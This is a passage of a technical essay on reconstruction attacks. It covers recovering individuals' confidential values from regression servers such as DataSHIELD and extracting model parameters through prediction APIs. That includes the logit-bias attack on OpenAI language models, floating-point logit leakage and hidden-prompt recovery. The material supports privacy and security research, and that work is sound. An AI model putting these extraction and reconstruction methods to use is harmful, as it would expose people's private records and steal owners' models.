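When the details matched only one establishment, the dummy attack recovered its turnover exactly. The researchers tested the leverage attack only with the exact size. Its average error was about 0.1% for uniquely identified establishments and about one part in a million for the 13 largest establishments. If several establishments matched the details, the estimates could be very inaccurate.

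The 66% figure is a more realistic measure of the risk than the overall 3.4%, because an attacker can usually find out a firm's state, legal form and sector. Large firms are especially exposed, and their competitors have the most reason to want the data.

The attacker also has to know that the target took part in the survey. If it did not, the dummy might pick out a different establishment with the same details, and the attacker would learn the wrong turnover without realising it. Some of the recovered figures were estimates that the researchers had filled in for missing values and treated as observed.

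### Rebuilding a suppressed table

Regressions can also reveal tables that the server refuses to release. A saturated model contains a dummy variable for each category and each combination of categories, so it has as many coefficients as the table has cells and fits every cell's average exactly.

In the eight-person firm, a user can regress the secret bit on three dummies, for "woman", "Legal" and "woman in Legal". The server returns a constant of 1/2 and coefficients of −1/6, 0 and 2/3. The user adds up the ones that apply to each group:

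| Group | Sum of coefficients | People | Number with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in Sales | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Women in Sales | 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| Men in Legal | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Women in Legal | 1/2 − 1/6 + 0 + 2/3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ronning and colleagues show that the same attack works on logistic regression and on Poisson regression, which researchers use for counts. In the logistic version of this example, the coefficient for "woman in Legal" would grow without limit because everyone in that group has the condition, and its enormous size would reveal her bit. A server that suppresses small cells in its tables therefore has to apply the same rule to combinations of categories in its regressions.

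### Ordinary regressions as equations

An attacker does not always need an unusual predictor. In a logistic regression, as in a linear one, the residuals multiplied by any predictor add up to zero. If *p*ᵢ is the fitted probability for person *i*, then

Σ *x*ᵢ*s*ᵢ = Σ *x*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

An attacker who knows everyone's *x* can calculate the right-hand side from the coefficients, so each coefficient gives a linear equation in the secret bits.

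Suppose the eight employees, from row 1 to row 8, are 29, 34, 38, 41, 45, 52, 57 and 63 years old. A user runs a logistic regression of the secret bit on age. The equation for the constant shows that four people have the condition, and the equation for age shows that their ages add up to 169. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight people, but only two give this total. The four people are either in rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 or in rows 2, 3, 5 and 6.

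Economists often add the square of age to a regression, because many outcomes rise and then fall over a lifetime. If the user does this, the server also reveals the sum of the squared ages, which is 7,559. Only the first group has that sum. If the server returns enough digits, a single regression reveals everyone's condition without any dummies or artificial outliers.

With thousands of people, a few equations would leave a vast number of possible columns, so the attacker would need many regressions. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, worked out when such an attack succeeds. They used the fact that a bit has only two possible values. Any function *g* of a bit *s* can therefore be written as

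*g*(*s*) = *g*(0) + *s*[*g*(1) − *g*(0)],

which is linear in *s*. Many statistical methods choose their coefficients so that some sum over all the records equals zero, and this formula turns any such sum into a linear equation. Even the error rate of a published decision tree gives the attacker one. The attacker can then solve the equations by least squares, or by linear-program decoding if some of the answers are badly wrong.

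Kasiviswanathan and colleagues considered a server that releases the same kind of regression for every set of *k* attributes. If the noise in each coefficient is much smaller than 1/√*n*, an attacker can recover nearly all the secret bits. A coefficient's sampling error also shrinks as 1/√*n*, so the noise needed to stop the attack may be no larger than the uncertainty researchers already accept.

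The theorem for regressions requires the number of attributes to be at least proportional to the number of people. Few social surveys have thousands of attributes, although genetic datasets can. A user who can create new columns by transforming old ones might get around this requirement, but the theorem does not cover such columns.

### Covariances and DataSHIELD

DataSHIELD is open-source software that lets researchers analyse data held by several institutions without moving the data. The project began in 2009, according to *DataSHIELD*, a paper about the platform. The researcher sends commands to each institution's server, which runs them and returns summary statistics. *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2023) showed that systems of this kind are vulnerable if users can obtain covariances, which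 measure how two columns vary together.

The covariance between the secret column *s* and another column *v* is

cov(*v*, *s*) = (Σ *v*ᵢ*s*ᵢ − *n* v̄ s̄)/(*n* − 1).

If the attacker knows every value in *v* and can get the mean of *s*, the only unknown part of their covariance is Σ *v*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. Each covariance therefore gives a linear equation in the hidden values, which need not be bits. An attacker who can create *n* independent columns with known contents on the server can solve for all of *s*. These columns can contain arbitrary decimals, so a minimum category size would not stop the attack.

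*Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that a malicious analyst may be able to recreate some individual data through a series of unusual calculations. DataSHIELD's protection relies on users being "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the rules but may study whatever they receive. The servers also log every analysis, so an institution can identify an attacker afterwards and withdraw their access. According to the paper, there are no known malicious attacks on DataSHIELD.

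A small site can expose people even without an attack. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2026) considers sites that share only their cross-product matrix, whose entries are the summed products of each pair of columns. For yes-or-no columns, the entries are counts. In an example from a children's hospital's COVID-19 data, the matrix showed that the group contained exactly one male patient and one positive test. The entry for that pair of columns is therefore 1 if the male patient tested positive and 0 if he did not. For larger matrices, an attacker can use integer programming, a method for solving equations in whole numbers, to search for a set of records that fits every entry.

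### Rebuilding a refused regression

If an agency wants to hide a relationship between variables, refusing to run the regression that describes it is not enough, because users can often calculate its results from those of other regressions.

Suppose a server refuses to predict medical spending (*M*) from travel spending (*T*) and age (*A*) together, but allows every regression with one predictor. Write *S*ᵢⱼ for the cross-product of variables *i* and *j*, after subtracting each variable's mean. The coefficient from a regression of *i* on *j* alone is *b*ᵢ|ⱼ = *S*ᵢⱼ/*S*ⱼⱼ, so

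*S*ᵢⱼ = *b*ᵢ|ⱼ *S*ⱼⱼ.

The user can get *S*ⱼⱼ from the variable's standard deviation, which Gomatam and colleagues assume is available. Suppose *S*ⱼⱼ is 100 for all three variables, and the permitted regressions have these coefficients:

- *M* on *T*: 0.8, so *S*_MT = 80.
- *M* on *A*: 0.7, so *S*_MA = 70.
- *T* on *A*: 0.5, so *S*_TA = 50.

The two coefficients in the refused regression, *b*_T and *b*_A, must satisfy

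100*b*_T + 50*b*_A = 80

50*b*_T + 100*b*_A = 70.

The solution is *b*_T = 0.6 and *b*_A = 0.4. The user can also calculate that this regression explains 76% of the variation in medical spending.

Gomatam and colleagues show that other rules fail for the same reason. A server might require a minimum number of predictors, or allow only one regression of each size, but under either rule it can still release enough equations to determine every cross-product. To hide *S*_MT, the server has to refuse every regression that includes both medical and travel spending, even if both are only predictors.

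The user can still put limits on the hidden number, because no weighted combination of the variables can have a negative variance. A matrix of cross-products that meets this condition is called positive semidefinite. With three variables and one missing entry, a simple formula gives the limits. In the example, *S*_MT must be between about −27 and 97, so the user learns little. But if medical and travel spending both had a correlation of 0.95 with age, *S*_MT would have to be between 80.5 and 100.

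When more entries are missing, the attacker can use semidefinite programming, a standard method for optimising over positive semidefinite matrices, to find the highest and lowest possible value of each. The attacker can also sample many matrices that fit the known entries and calculate the hidden regression from each. If the results are all similar, the server has protected very little by refusing to run the regression.

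### Defences and their costs

Gomatam and colleagues propose several rules that a server could enforce automatically:

- Users may use identifying attributes such as age, race and sex as predictors but not as outcomes.
- Every dummy must cover at least three records whose outcomes are not all the same.
- Users may not split a continuous variable into categories.
- Users may not subtract a chosen value from a variable before transforming it. They can still take the logarithm or square root of the variable itself.
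- The server refuses transformations that raise any record's leverage above a cutoff.

The minimum of three records blocks the basic dummy attack, and the ban on splitting variables blocks the version with two regressions. Researchers can no longer compare age bands or study small categories, although three records rarely support a strong conclusion. The rule about outcomes can also leak information, as can an auditing system that looks at the true answer before refusing. If a server rejects a dummy that the user knows covers three people, the user can infer that all three have the same outcome.

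The ban on subtracting a chosen value blocks the formula 1/(|*x* − *x*ₘ| + ε) but not *e*ˣ, so the server also needs a leverage limit. One rule of thumb treats a record as influential if its leverage is more than twice the average. That limit would be far too strict for a survey of businesses, where a few firms are much larger than the rest and have high leverage in ordinary regressions. Gomatam and colleagues suggest keeping the cutoff secret, but a user could find it by making a predictor more extreme until the server refuses.

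These rules do not block the regression on age and age squared, because it uses only permitted transformations. To block it, a server needs a minimum number of records, a limit on the number of regressions, or noise.

*Strengths and limitations of non-disclosive data analysis* describes a case in which such restrictions did little harm to model performance. The researchers used DataSHIELD to predict breast cancer survival. DataSHIELD blocked one type of model because training it would have disclosed individual data at some sites. That model performed slightly better when the researchers trained it with full access to the data. The models that DataSHIELD allowed performed about as well as they did with full access.

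A server can also add noise to the coefficients, but an attacker may be able to average it away. The dummy attack gives the same answer whatever other predictors are in the regression, so if the noise is different for each regression, the attacker can vary those predictors and collect many noisy estimates of the same person's value.

It is also hard to decide how much noise to add, because one record can change a regression on 20 people far more than a regression on 20,000. Chetty and Friedman (2019), in *A Practical Method to Reduce Privacy Loss When Disclosing Statistics*, address this for data divided into many small groups, such as neighbourhoods. They calculate how much one record could change the estimate in each group, and use the largest change to set the noise for all of them. This lets an agency publish estimates for very small groups, but without the formal guarantee of differential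 privacy.

Bleninger and colleagues say that an agency can easily prevent attacks like theirs once it knows about them, but that there may be many other attacks, some of them not obvious. The dummy attack needs only one regression, so an agency that discovers the method from its logs may already have released the data.

### Whether coefficients are safe in practice

Ritchie (2019), in *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients*, argues that linear regression coefficients pose no substantive risk in realistic settings. In this view, research facilities should treat them as "safe statistics", which staff can release without checking each one. A working paper by Ritchie, *Operationalising ‘safe statistics’*, sets out the reasoning:

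1. A coefficient mixes the values of all the records, so nobody can normally trace it to one of them.
2. Subtracting the coefficients of two regressions that differ by one record does not reveal that record, because adding it changes the weight of every other record too.
3. A category with a single record does reveal its outcome, but only to someone who knows that the record is alone in the category and knows its other predictors. Such a category also adds nothing to the research, so a sensible researcher would leave it out.
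4. Researchers could create such cases deliberately, but there is no evidence from any country that one has. Preventing this is the job of the process that approves researchers.

As an extra precaution, facilities can require at least ten more records than coefficients and ask researchers to leave at least one coefficient out of their published results.

The constant in a regression makes the residuals add up to zero, so the fitted values have the same total as the true outcomes. An attacker who knows everyone's age can regress a secret 0/1 indicator of a condition on age for the whole firm, then repeat the regression without a woman in Legal. If the fitted values add up to 4 in the first regression and 3 in the second, she must have the condition. The same subtraction works in a firm of 8,000 people. Withholding the constant from the output prevents this only if the user cannot get the mean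 of the outcome, since the constant can be calculated from the means and the other coefficients.

However, Ritchie is mainly considering secure facilities whose researchers can already work with the detailed records. These researchers have no need to extract a value through a regression. The person who might try is a reader of the published results, who cannot choose the predictors, and the argument is convincing in that case. Ritchie cites work at Statistics New Zealand, which found that a regression would need to explain about 99% of the variation before approximate disclosure became realistic.

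A user of a remote analysis server chooses the regression but cannot see the records, so they have an incentive to manipulate the regression that someone with direct access to the records lacks. Ritchie acknowledges that deliberate manipulation is a potential concern for systems that release regressions automatically. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that such a server is safe, as it is for Diffix.

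The classification of other statistics has also changed. In *Disclosure risks in odds ratios and logistic regression*, Derrick, Green, Ritchie and a fourth author conclude that facilities should treat odds ratios and risk ratios calculated directly from data as "unsafe". These ratios compare how common an outcome is in two groups. A ratio of zero, for example, means that nobody in one of the groups has the outcome.

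### Differentially private regression

A server can give regressions a formal privacy guarantee by adding noise to the cross-products and calculating the coefficients from the noisy versions. Users can then run any linear regression on those variables without using more of the privacy budget. The server does not need to refuse particular regressions, and the noise limits what any of the attacks can reveal.

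The medical spending example shows how accuracy depends on the size of the data set. Suppose the cross-products of 100 come from 1,000 people, the agency has scaled each variable to have a mean of zero and lie between −1 and 1, and the means are already public. The two coefficients depend on five cross-products, and one person can change each by at most 1. With ε = 1 and basic composition, the server adds Laplace noise with a scale of 5 to each cross-product, so the typical error in each is about 7.

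This table shows the approximate effect on the travel coefficient, whose true value is 0.6:

| People | Typical error from privacy noise | Ordinary sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.0057 |
| 100,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 |

The error from the privacy noise shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. Protection therefore reduces accuracy only slightly for 100,000 people but substantially for 1,000. With 100 people, the noise would be almost as large as the cross-products, and the coefficients would be nearly meaningless.

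Adding variables makes this worse. Twenty variables have 210 cross-products, so under basic composition the noise in each one would be 42 times as large. Advanced composition would reduce the noise, but dummies for small categories would still be hard to study because their cross-products are small.

Researchers also need to know how far to trust a noisy coefficient. Standard software calculates the margin of error as if the data were exact, so it would report 0.018 for the smallest data set in the table and miss most of the real uncertainty. *Differentially Private Significance Tests for Regression Coefficients* addresses the related question of whether a coefficient would have been statistically significant in the confidential data. Its tests are differentially private, so a researcher can check a finding without seeing the exact regression.

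## Recovering a hidden model from repeated queries

So far, the unknowns in the attacker's equations have been facts about people. When a company lets outsiders query a machine-learning model, the unknowns are the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute every answer. Outsiders usually send queries from a program, through an interface called an API. They know each query and its answer, which together give them an equation in the parameters. Model extraction means using these answers to recover the parameters, or to copy the model's behaviour without recovering them.

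### Solving for a logistic regression

The attack on logistic regression in the last section used known coefficients to find hidden outcomes. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used known predictions to find hidden coefficients. At the time, Amazon, Google and other companies hosted models for their customers, and some let customers charge other people for predictions. A logistic regression with *d* inputs returned a confidence score between 0 and 1,

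*f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*w*·*x* + β))),

where *w*·*x* is short for *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d. The attacker can undo the curve by taking the log-odds of the score:

ln[*f*(*x*)/(1 − *f*(*x*))] = *w*·*x* + β.

This is a linear equation with *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 exact scores are enough if the inputs give independent equations. With two inputs, the attacker needs three queries:

| Input | Score | Log-odds | Equation |
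|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | *w*₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | *w*₂ + β = −1.5 |

The hidden model therefore has *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = −0.5 and β = −1.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions in this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. On Google's service, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set.

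Returning only the predicted class would slow this attack but not stop it. The attacker can change an input little by little until the class flips, which happens where *w*·*x* + β is close to zero. Recovering the model this way took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with confidence scores.

Neural networks give nonlinear equations, so the attacker has to search for parameters that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that made the same prediction as the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

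The attacker may need fewer equations than there are unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 equations to attack a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters. Many settings of the parameters fit those equations, but the one they found gave probabilities that differed from the original's by only around a tenth of a percentage point. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data, with about a twentieth of the queries that attacking the original directly would have taken.

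### Gradients reveal more per query

A company might also want to explain its model's decisions. For an image classifier, a common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the result. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can recover a model with far fewer queries from gradients than from predictions.

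In a linear model, the gradient is simply the list of weights, so one query reveals them all. Milli and colleagues also worked out an attack on a network with one hidden layer of *h* units,

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ max(*A*ᵢ·*x*, 0).

Each unit is either off and contributes nothing, or on and contributes a linear term. The gradient at any point is the sum of *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ over the units that are on, so it stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. It then changes by that unit's *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ.

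For example, if *f*(*x*) = 3 max(*x*₁, 0) − 2 max(*x*₂, 0), the gradient is (3, −2) at the point (1, 1) and (0, −2) at (−1, 1). The difference, (3, 0), is the weight vector of the first unit. The attacker draws a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find each place where the gradient changes. This gives every unit's weights except their signs, which the attacker gets by solving 2*h* more equations.

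An attacker who receives gradients needs fewer queries because each answer contains more numbers. With 784 inputs, as in a small image, and 100 hidden units, the formula has 78,500 parameters. An ordinary answer supplies one number, so the attacker needs tens of thousands of answers. A gradient and a prediction together supply 785 numbers, so 100 such answers would match the number of parameters. The binary searches in Milli and colleagues' method increase the number of queries by a factor that grows only logarithmically with *h*.

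A simpler approach, tested on larger networks, trains a copy to match the hidden model's gradients as well as its predictions. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the copy of one network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For two much deeper image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. These experiments measured how well the copies classified images, which is weaker evidence than recovering the weights. Blurring the explanations by averaging each gradient over slightly altered inputs did practically nothing to protect the model.

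### The width and last layer of a language model

These attacks on whole networks do not extend to large language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that such models are far larger, have more complicated layers, and take words as input, which prevents an attacker from estimating a gradient by changing an input slightly. Carlini and colleagues attacked the last layer instead.

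A language model turns a prompt into a list of *h* numbers, its final hidden state. It then multiplies the list by a matrix *W* to get one score, or logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The number *h*, called the model's width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. One version of Meta's LLaMA model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

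Every list of 32,000 logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of *W*. This is easier to see with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Suppose the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and three prompts produce these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 4) |

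An outsider who sees only the last column can check that C's logits are twice A's minus B's. The logits for further prompts would also be combinations of A's and B's. The number of independent lists of logits, called the rank, is therefore two, so the model's width is two.

Rounding errors in a real model make every list slightly independent of the others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which the independent part of the data suddenly became tiny. They tested this on six open models of known width, and the estimate was within one of the true width for five. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 dimensions at its normal precision.

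The attacker can also recover *W* from the same lists, up to a change of coordinates. The matrix with A's and B's logits as its columns equals *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix *G* made from the two hidden states. The attacker doesn't know *G*, and more queries would not help, because the owner could rewrite the hidden states in other coordinates, adjust *W* to match, and leave every answer unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved that this makes exact recovery of *W* impossible for the common language model designs.

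### What the attack cost

No service they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let users add a chosen number, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Log-probabilities differ from logits by an amount that is the same for every token in an answer, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another. The attacker picks a reference token *R* and adds a large bias *B* to four other tokens, which brings them into the top five along with *R*. If *y* is a log-probability and *z* a logit, then for each of the four tokens

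*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*.

With a bias of 20 and log-probabilities of −0.5 and −3.5, for example, token *i*'s logit is 17 below the reference token's.

To find the model's width, *h*, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than *h* tokens on slightly more than *h* prompts. At four logits per query, finding a width of 4,096 would take about 4.2 million queries. Recovering the full last layer of that model, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, would take about 33 million.

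With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five models that were in service on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

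OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The last layer holds only a small share of a model's parameters, about 131 million, or 2%, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, and no immediate practical harm from exposing the last layer alone.

OpenAI responded by stopping logit biases from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its API. Access has since narrowed for some models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return no probabilities, Microsoft's Azure service returns the top five, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return the top 20. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) investigates another defence, perturbing the logits to hide their rank.

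### Recovering scores from the chosen token alone

An API that returns no probabilities can still leak logits if it accepts a logit bias. The attacker asks for the most likely token, then raises the bias on another token until the model returns that token instead. The bias at which the output changes equals the gap between the two logits, and binary search finds it quickly. Moving an input until the predicted class flips works on the same principle.

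Carlini and colleagues made the search more efficient by biasing many tokens at once. Their best version recovered each logit to 18 bits of precision with an average of 3.7 queries. They also calculated the fewest queries any attack would need. They assumed that if the attacker can bias 300 tokens, each answer is a choice among roughly 300 tokens and conveys at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. Specifying a logit within a range of 100 to the same 18-bit precision takes about 24.6 bits, so the attacker needs at least three queries per logit.

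This method recovers only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to all of them would not change which is highest. In exact arithmetic, no series of biased queries can reveal this shared offset. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding reveals it in practice. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the values they can store are twice as far apart just above a power of two as just below it.

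Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and very slightly more than 4 to the second. The second token should win by a tiny margin, but its total is just above 32, where the computer rounds the margin away and produces a tie. If both logits were 0.125 lower, the totals would be just below 32, where the stored values are closer together. The computer would then round the second total to a number slightly above the first, and the second token would win. If the first token wins ties, the attacker can therefore learn something about the logits' actual size from which token wins, even though the gap between them is the same in both cases.

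By repeating such tests, Chen and Gong can recover two exact logits in at most 52 queries. The method requires the model to give the same scores each time and the attacker to know their approximate range. It worked on all 128 prompts they tried with a small public model, on each of three widely used programs for running language models. In a separate test, they used only token choices to recover the whole last layer of a small model, a 512-by-64 matrix, up to the usual change of coordinates. Large commercial models have last layers thousands of times bigger, but the result shows that withholding probabilities does not by itself keep the last layer secret.

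### Low rank across whole replies

The width limits the logits for one next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in how models continue a text over many tokens. They built large tables of logits, with a row for each prompt and columns for many possible continuations. In a wide range of models, a table of much lower rank approximated the original well, so each row was close to a weighted sum of a limited number of other rows. The researchers could also generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

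If the rank were exactly *d*, an outsider would need only *d* well-chosen prompts to describe how the model responds to every prompt. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) develops this idea into an extraction method and proves that it works. The algorithm requests logits after texts it chooses and produces a copy whose output distribution is close to the original's. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length. The attacker needs access to logits, because learning from ordinary samples of text is probably infeasible in the worst case, even for some models of rank two.

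However, the proof requires the approximation error to fall like 1/*d*^*C*, where *d* is the rank and *C* is some large constant. When the researchers measured a real model with about a billion parameters, the error fell only like 1/*d*^0.1, so halving it takes a rank about 1,000 times higher. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone can copy a commercial model efficiently. The researchers also demonstrated a simplified version of the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

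### What the top scores leave open

An API that returns scores for only the top *K* tokens leaves the rest of the distribution uncertain. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated exactly how much uncertainty remains after a single answer obtained without logit bias.

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, and the API reveals that the top two have relative weights of 6 and 2. (The weight is *e* raised to the power of the logit.) Each of the three hidden tokens can have any weight from almost 0 up to 2, so together they weigh between 0 and 6. Their share of the total probability could be anything from 0 to 6/(8 + 6), or 43%. In general, with a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a total weight *Z* for the revealed tokens and a lowest revealed logit τ, the greatest possible share is

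*U* = (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ / (*Z* + (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ).

Nie and colleagues proved that *U* is also the largest distance between any two distributions that fit the answer. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

An attacker learns much more if the API returns actual probabilities instead of relative scores. In the example, an attacker who saw probabilities of 60% and 20% would know that the hidden tokens share exactly 20%, but not how it is divided among them. On a small model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the average uncertainty was 0.908 given the top 20 relative scores, but only 0.176 given the top 20 probabilities.

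The uncertainty in a single answer turned out to be a poor guide to whether someone could copy the model's abilities. Nie and colleagues had trained this model on school mathematics problems, which raised its score on a test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies, starting from the same original model, with different kinds of access:

| What the attacker obtains | Share of the improvement recovered |
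|---|---|
| Top scores on the text of the problems | 12% |
| All logits on the text of the problems | 56% |
| The model's written solutions | 96% |

Written solutions transferred nearly the whole skill, even though they contain no scores. A copy can learn from them how to work through a problem, whereas the scores in this test covered only the wording of the questions. The experiment used one small model and one narrow skill, and an attacker may not have the same starting model. But most language-model services exist mainly to sell written answers, so they cannot withhold them.

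*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats copying a model's function separately from recovering its parameters. It describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters, although attackers may still obtain important parts. That judgement is reasonable for outsiders who see only text or a few scores, but not for anyone with unlimited access to the numbers inside the model.

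### Counting equations when researchers can read activations

Suppose an AI company lets outside researchers study a model without giving them its weights. The researchers can run programs that read its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply a list of activations by a fixed matrix of weights.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights. If the input (1, 1) gives (3, 1) and the input (1, −1) gives (1, 5), these two queries provide four equations. The first output gives *a* + *b* = 3 and *a* − *b* = 1, so the first row of weights is (2, 1). The second output gives *c* + *d* = 1 and *c* − *d* = 5, so the second row is (3, −2).

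A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Each input gives 4,096 equations, one for each output. If the researchers put 4,096 independent inputs into the columns of a matrix *X* and the exact outputs into the columns of *Y*, then *Y* = *WX*, and the weights are

*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

The outputs they need also amount to about 16.8 million numbers. Fewer than 4,096 inputs would leave some combinations of weights undetermined. (If the layer also adds a constant to each output, they need one more input.)

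The researchers usually cannot set the activations directly, but each token in a prompt produces its own list of activations at every layer, so a few thousand tokens of varied text might be enough to recover a layer's weights. Unlike Carlini and colleagues, they can see the layer's inputs, so no unknown change of coordinates remains. Rounded outputs would give approximate weights, and extra inputs would reduce the error. If some outputs were badly wrong, the researchers could use linear-program decoding, as in the attacks on noisy counts. They could also record the activations around many layers during the same run, so unrestricted permission to download activations is close to permission to download the weights.

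### Counting the bits that leave

Researchers may not need to take raw activations away. Their programs could analyse the activations on the company's computers and return only summary results, such as how accurately some pattern of activations predicts a false statement. The amount of information that leaves is then much smaller:

| What leaves the server | Size |
|---|---|
| 10,000 results of 32 bits each | 40 kilobytes |
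| 10,000 written replies of 1,000 characters | 10 megabytes |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 layer at 16 bits per weight | 34 megabytes |
| An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight | 16 gigabytes |

The 10,000 results contain 320,000 bits, while the model contains 128 billion, or 400,000 times as many. There are at most 2^320,000 different sets of results, so a given method of attack can produce at most that many reconstructions. If all 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings of the weights were equally likely, the chance of recovering the right one would be at most 2^320,000 / 2^128,000,000,000, which is effectively zero. Choosing each query based on earlier results does not raise this limit, because those choices depend only on information that the count already includes.

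Even a program that could read the weights directly could fit only two of them into each 32-bit result. After 10,000 results, the researchers would have 20,000 weights out of 8 billion. Some weight values are more common than others, so the weights may compress somewhat, but they would have to shrink by a factor of 400,000 to fit into those 10,000 results.

The same count does not protect a small secret, since a 128-bit password in the model's hidden instructions would fit into four results, and a confidential instruction of 1,000 characters into 250. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an attacker who tries to recover a hidden prompt from the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens whose size equals the model's width.

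The unknown part of a model can also be small. Suppose the researchers already have a public model, and the company's version differs only by a change to one 4,096 × 4,096 layer. If that change has rank one, 8,191 numbers describe it, and ten thousand results can hold them all at full 32-bit precision. If the company's model is one of 1,000 known candidates, ten bits are enough to identify it.

A secret small enough to fit in the query results can still take many queries to recover. The width of a language model can be written in about 13 bits, but Carlini and colleagues needed up to millions of queries to find it. The bit count sets a minimum number of queries, and the actual number depends on what the attacker can ask.

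It also doesn't rule out a behavioural copy. The attacker can start from a public model already trained on the language and much of the subject, so the answers only have to supply what it lacks. The face-recognition attack succeeded with a tenth as many equations as parameters. The 10 megabytes of written replies in the table are 1,600 times smaller than the model, but the mathematics experiment suggests that a copy trained on replies can acquire most of a narrow skill. A set of 10,000 numerical results would usually be much less useful for copying, unless the researchers had chosen them for that purpose.

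### Where the comparison with databases fails

An attacker who learns one person's diagnosis from a database has already done harm, but a single model weight is worthless without the others, and even a complete last layer is of limited use. A model's owner can therefore tolerate leaks that would be unacceptable in a census, provided that an attacker cannot combine them into a working model or learn from them a smaller secret it contains.

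Many settings of a model's parameters can produce identical answers, but this does not protect the owner, because any of them would make a perfect copy. Uncertainty about the exact solution therefore also matters less here than in database reconstruction, where critics of the census reconstruction argued that people are safe if many different databases fit the published tables.

Differential privacy does not directly apply to hiding a model's parameters, because it compares two databases that differ in one person's record, and parameters have no equivalent of a person. Training a model with differential privacy protects the training records, not the parameters. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone in the data, but an attacker can recover its parameters immediately.

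They suggested a guarantee that users could not distinguish between closely neighbouring parameters, but left open how it would work. It is hard to choose what counts as a neighbour. Hiding a small change to one weight would not stop anyone from making a good copy, but hiding large differences would require good and bad models to give similar answers, so customers would have no reason to pay for the good one.

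Statistical agencies want users to learn general patterns, such as the link between smoking and cancer, and try to hide only information about individuals. The owner of a commercial model wants to protect the general patterns themselves. Every useful answer reveals a little about them, whether or not the customer intends to copy the model.

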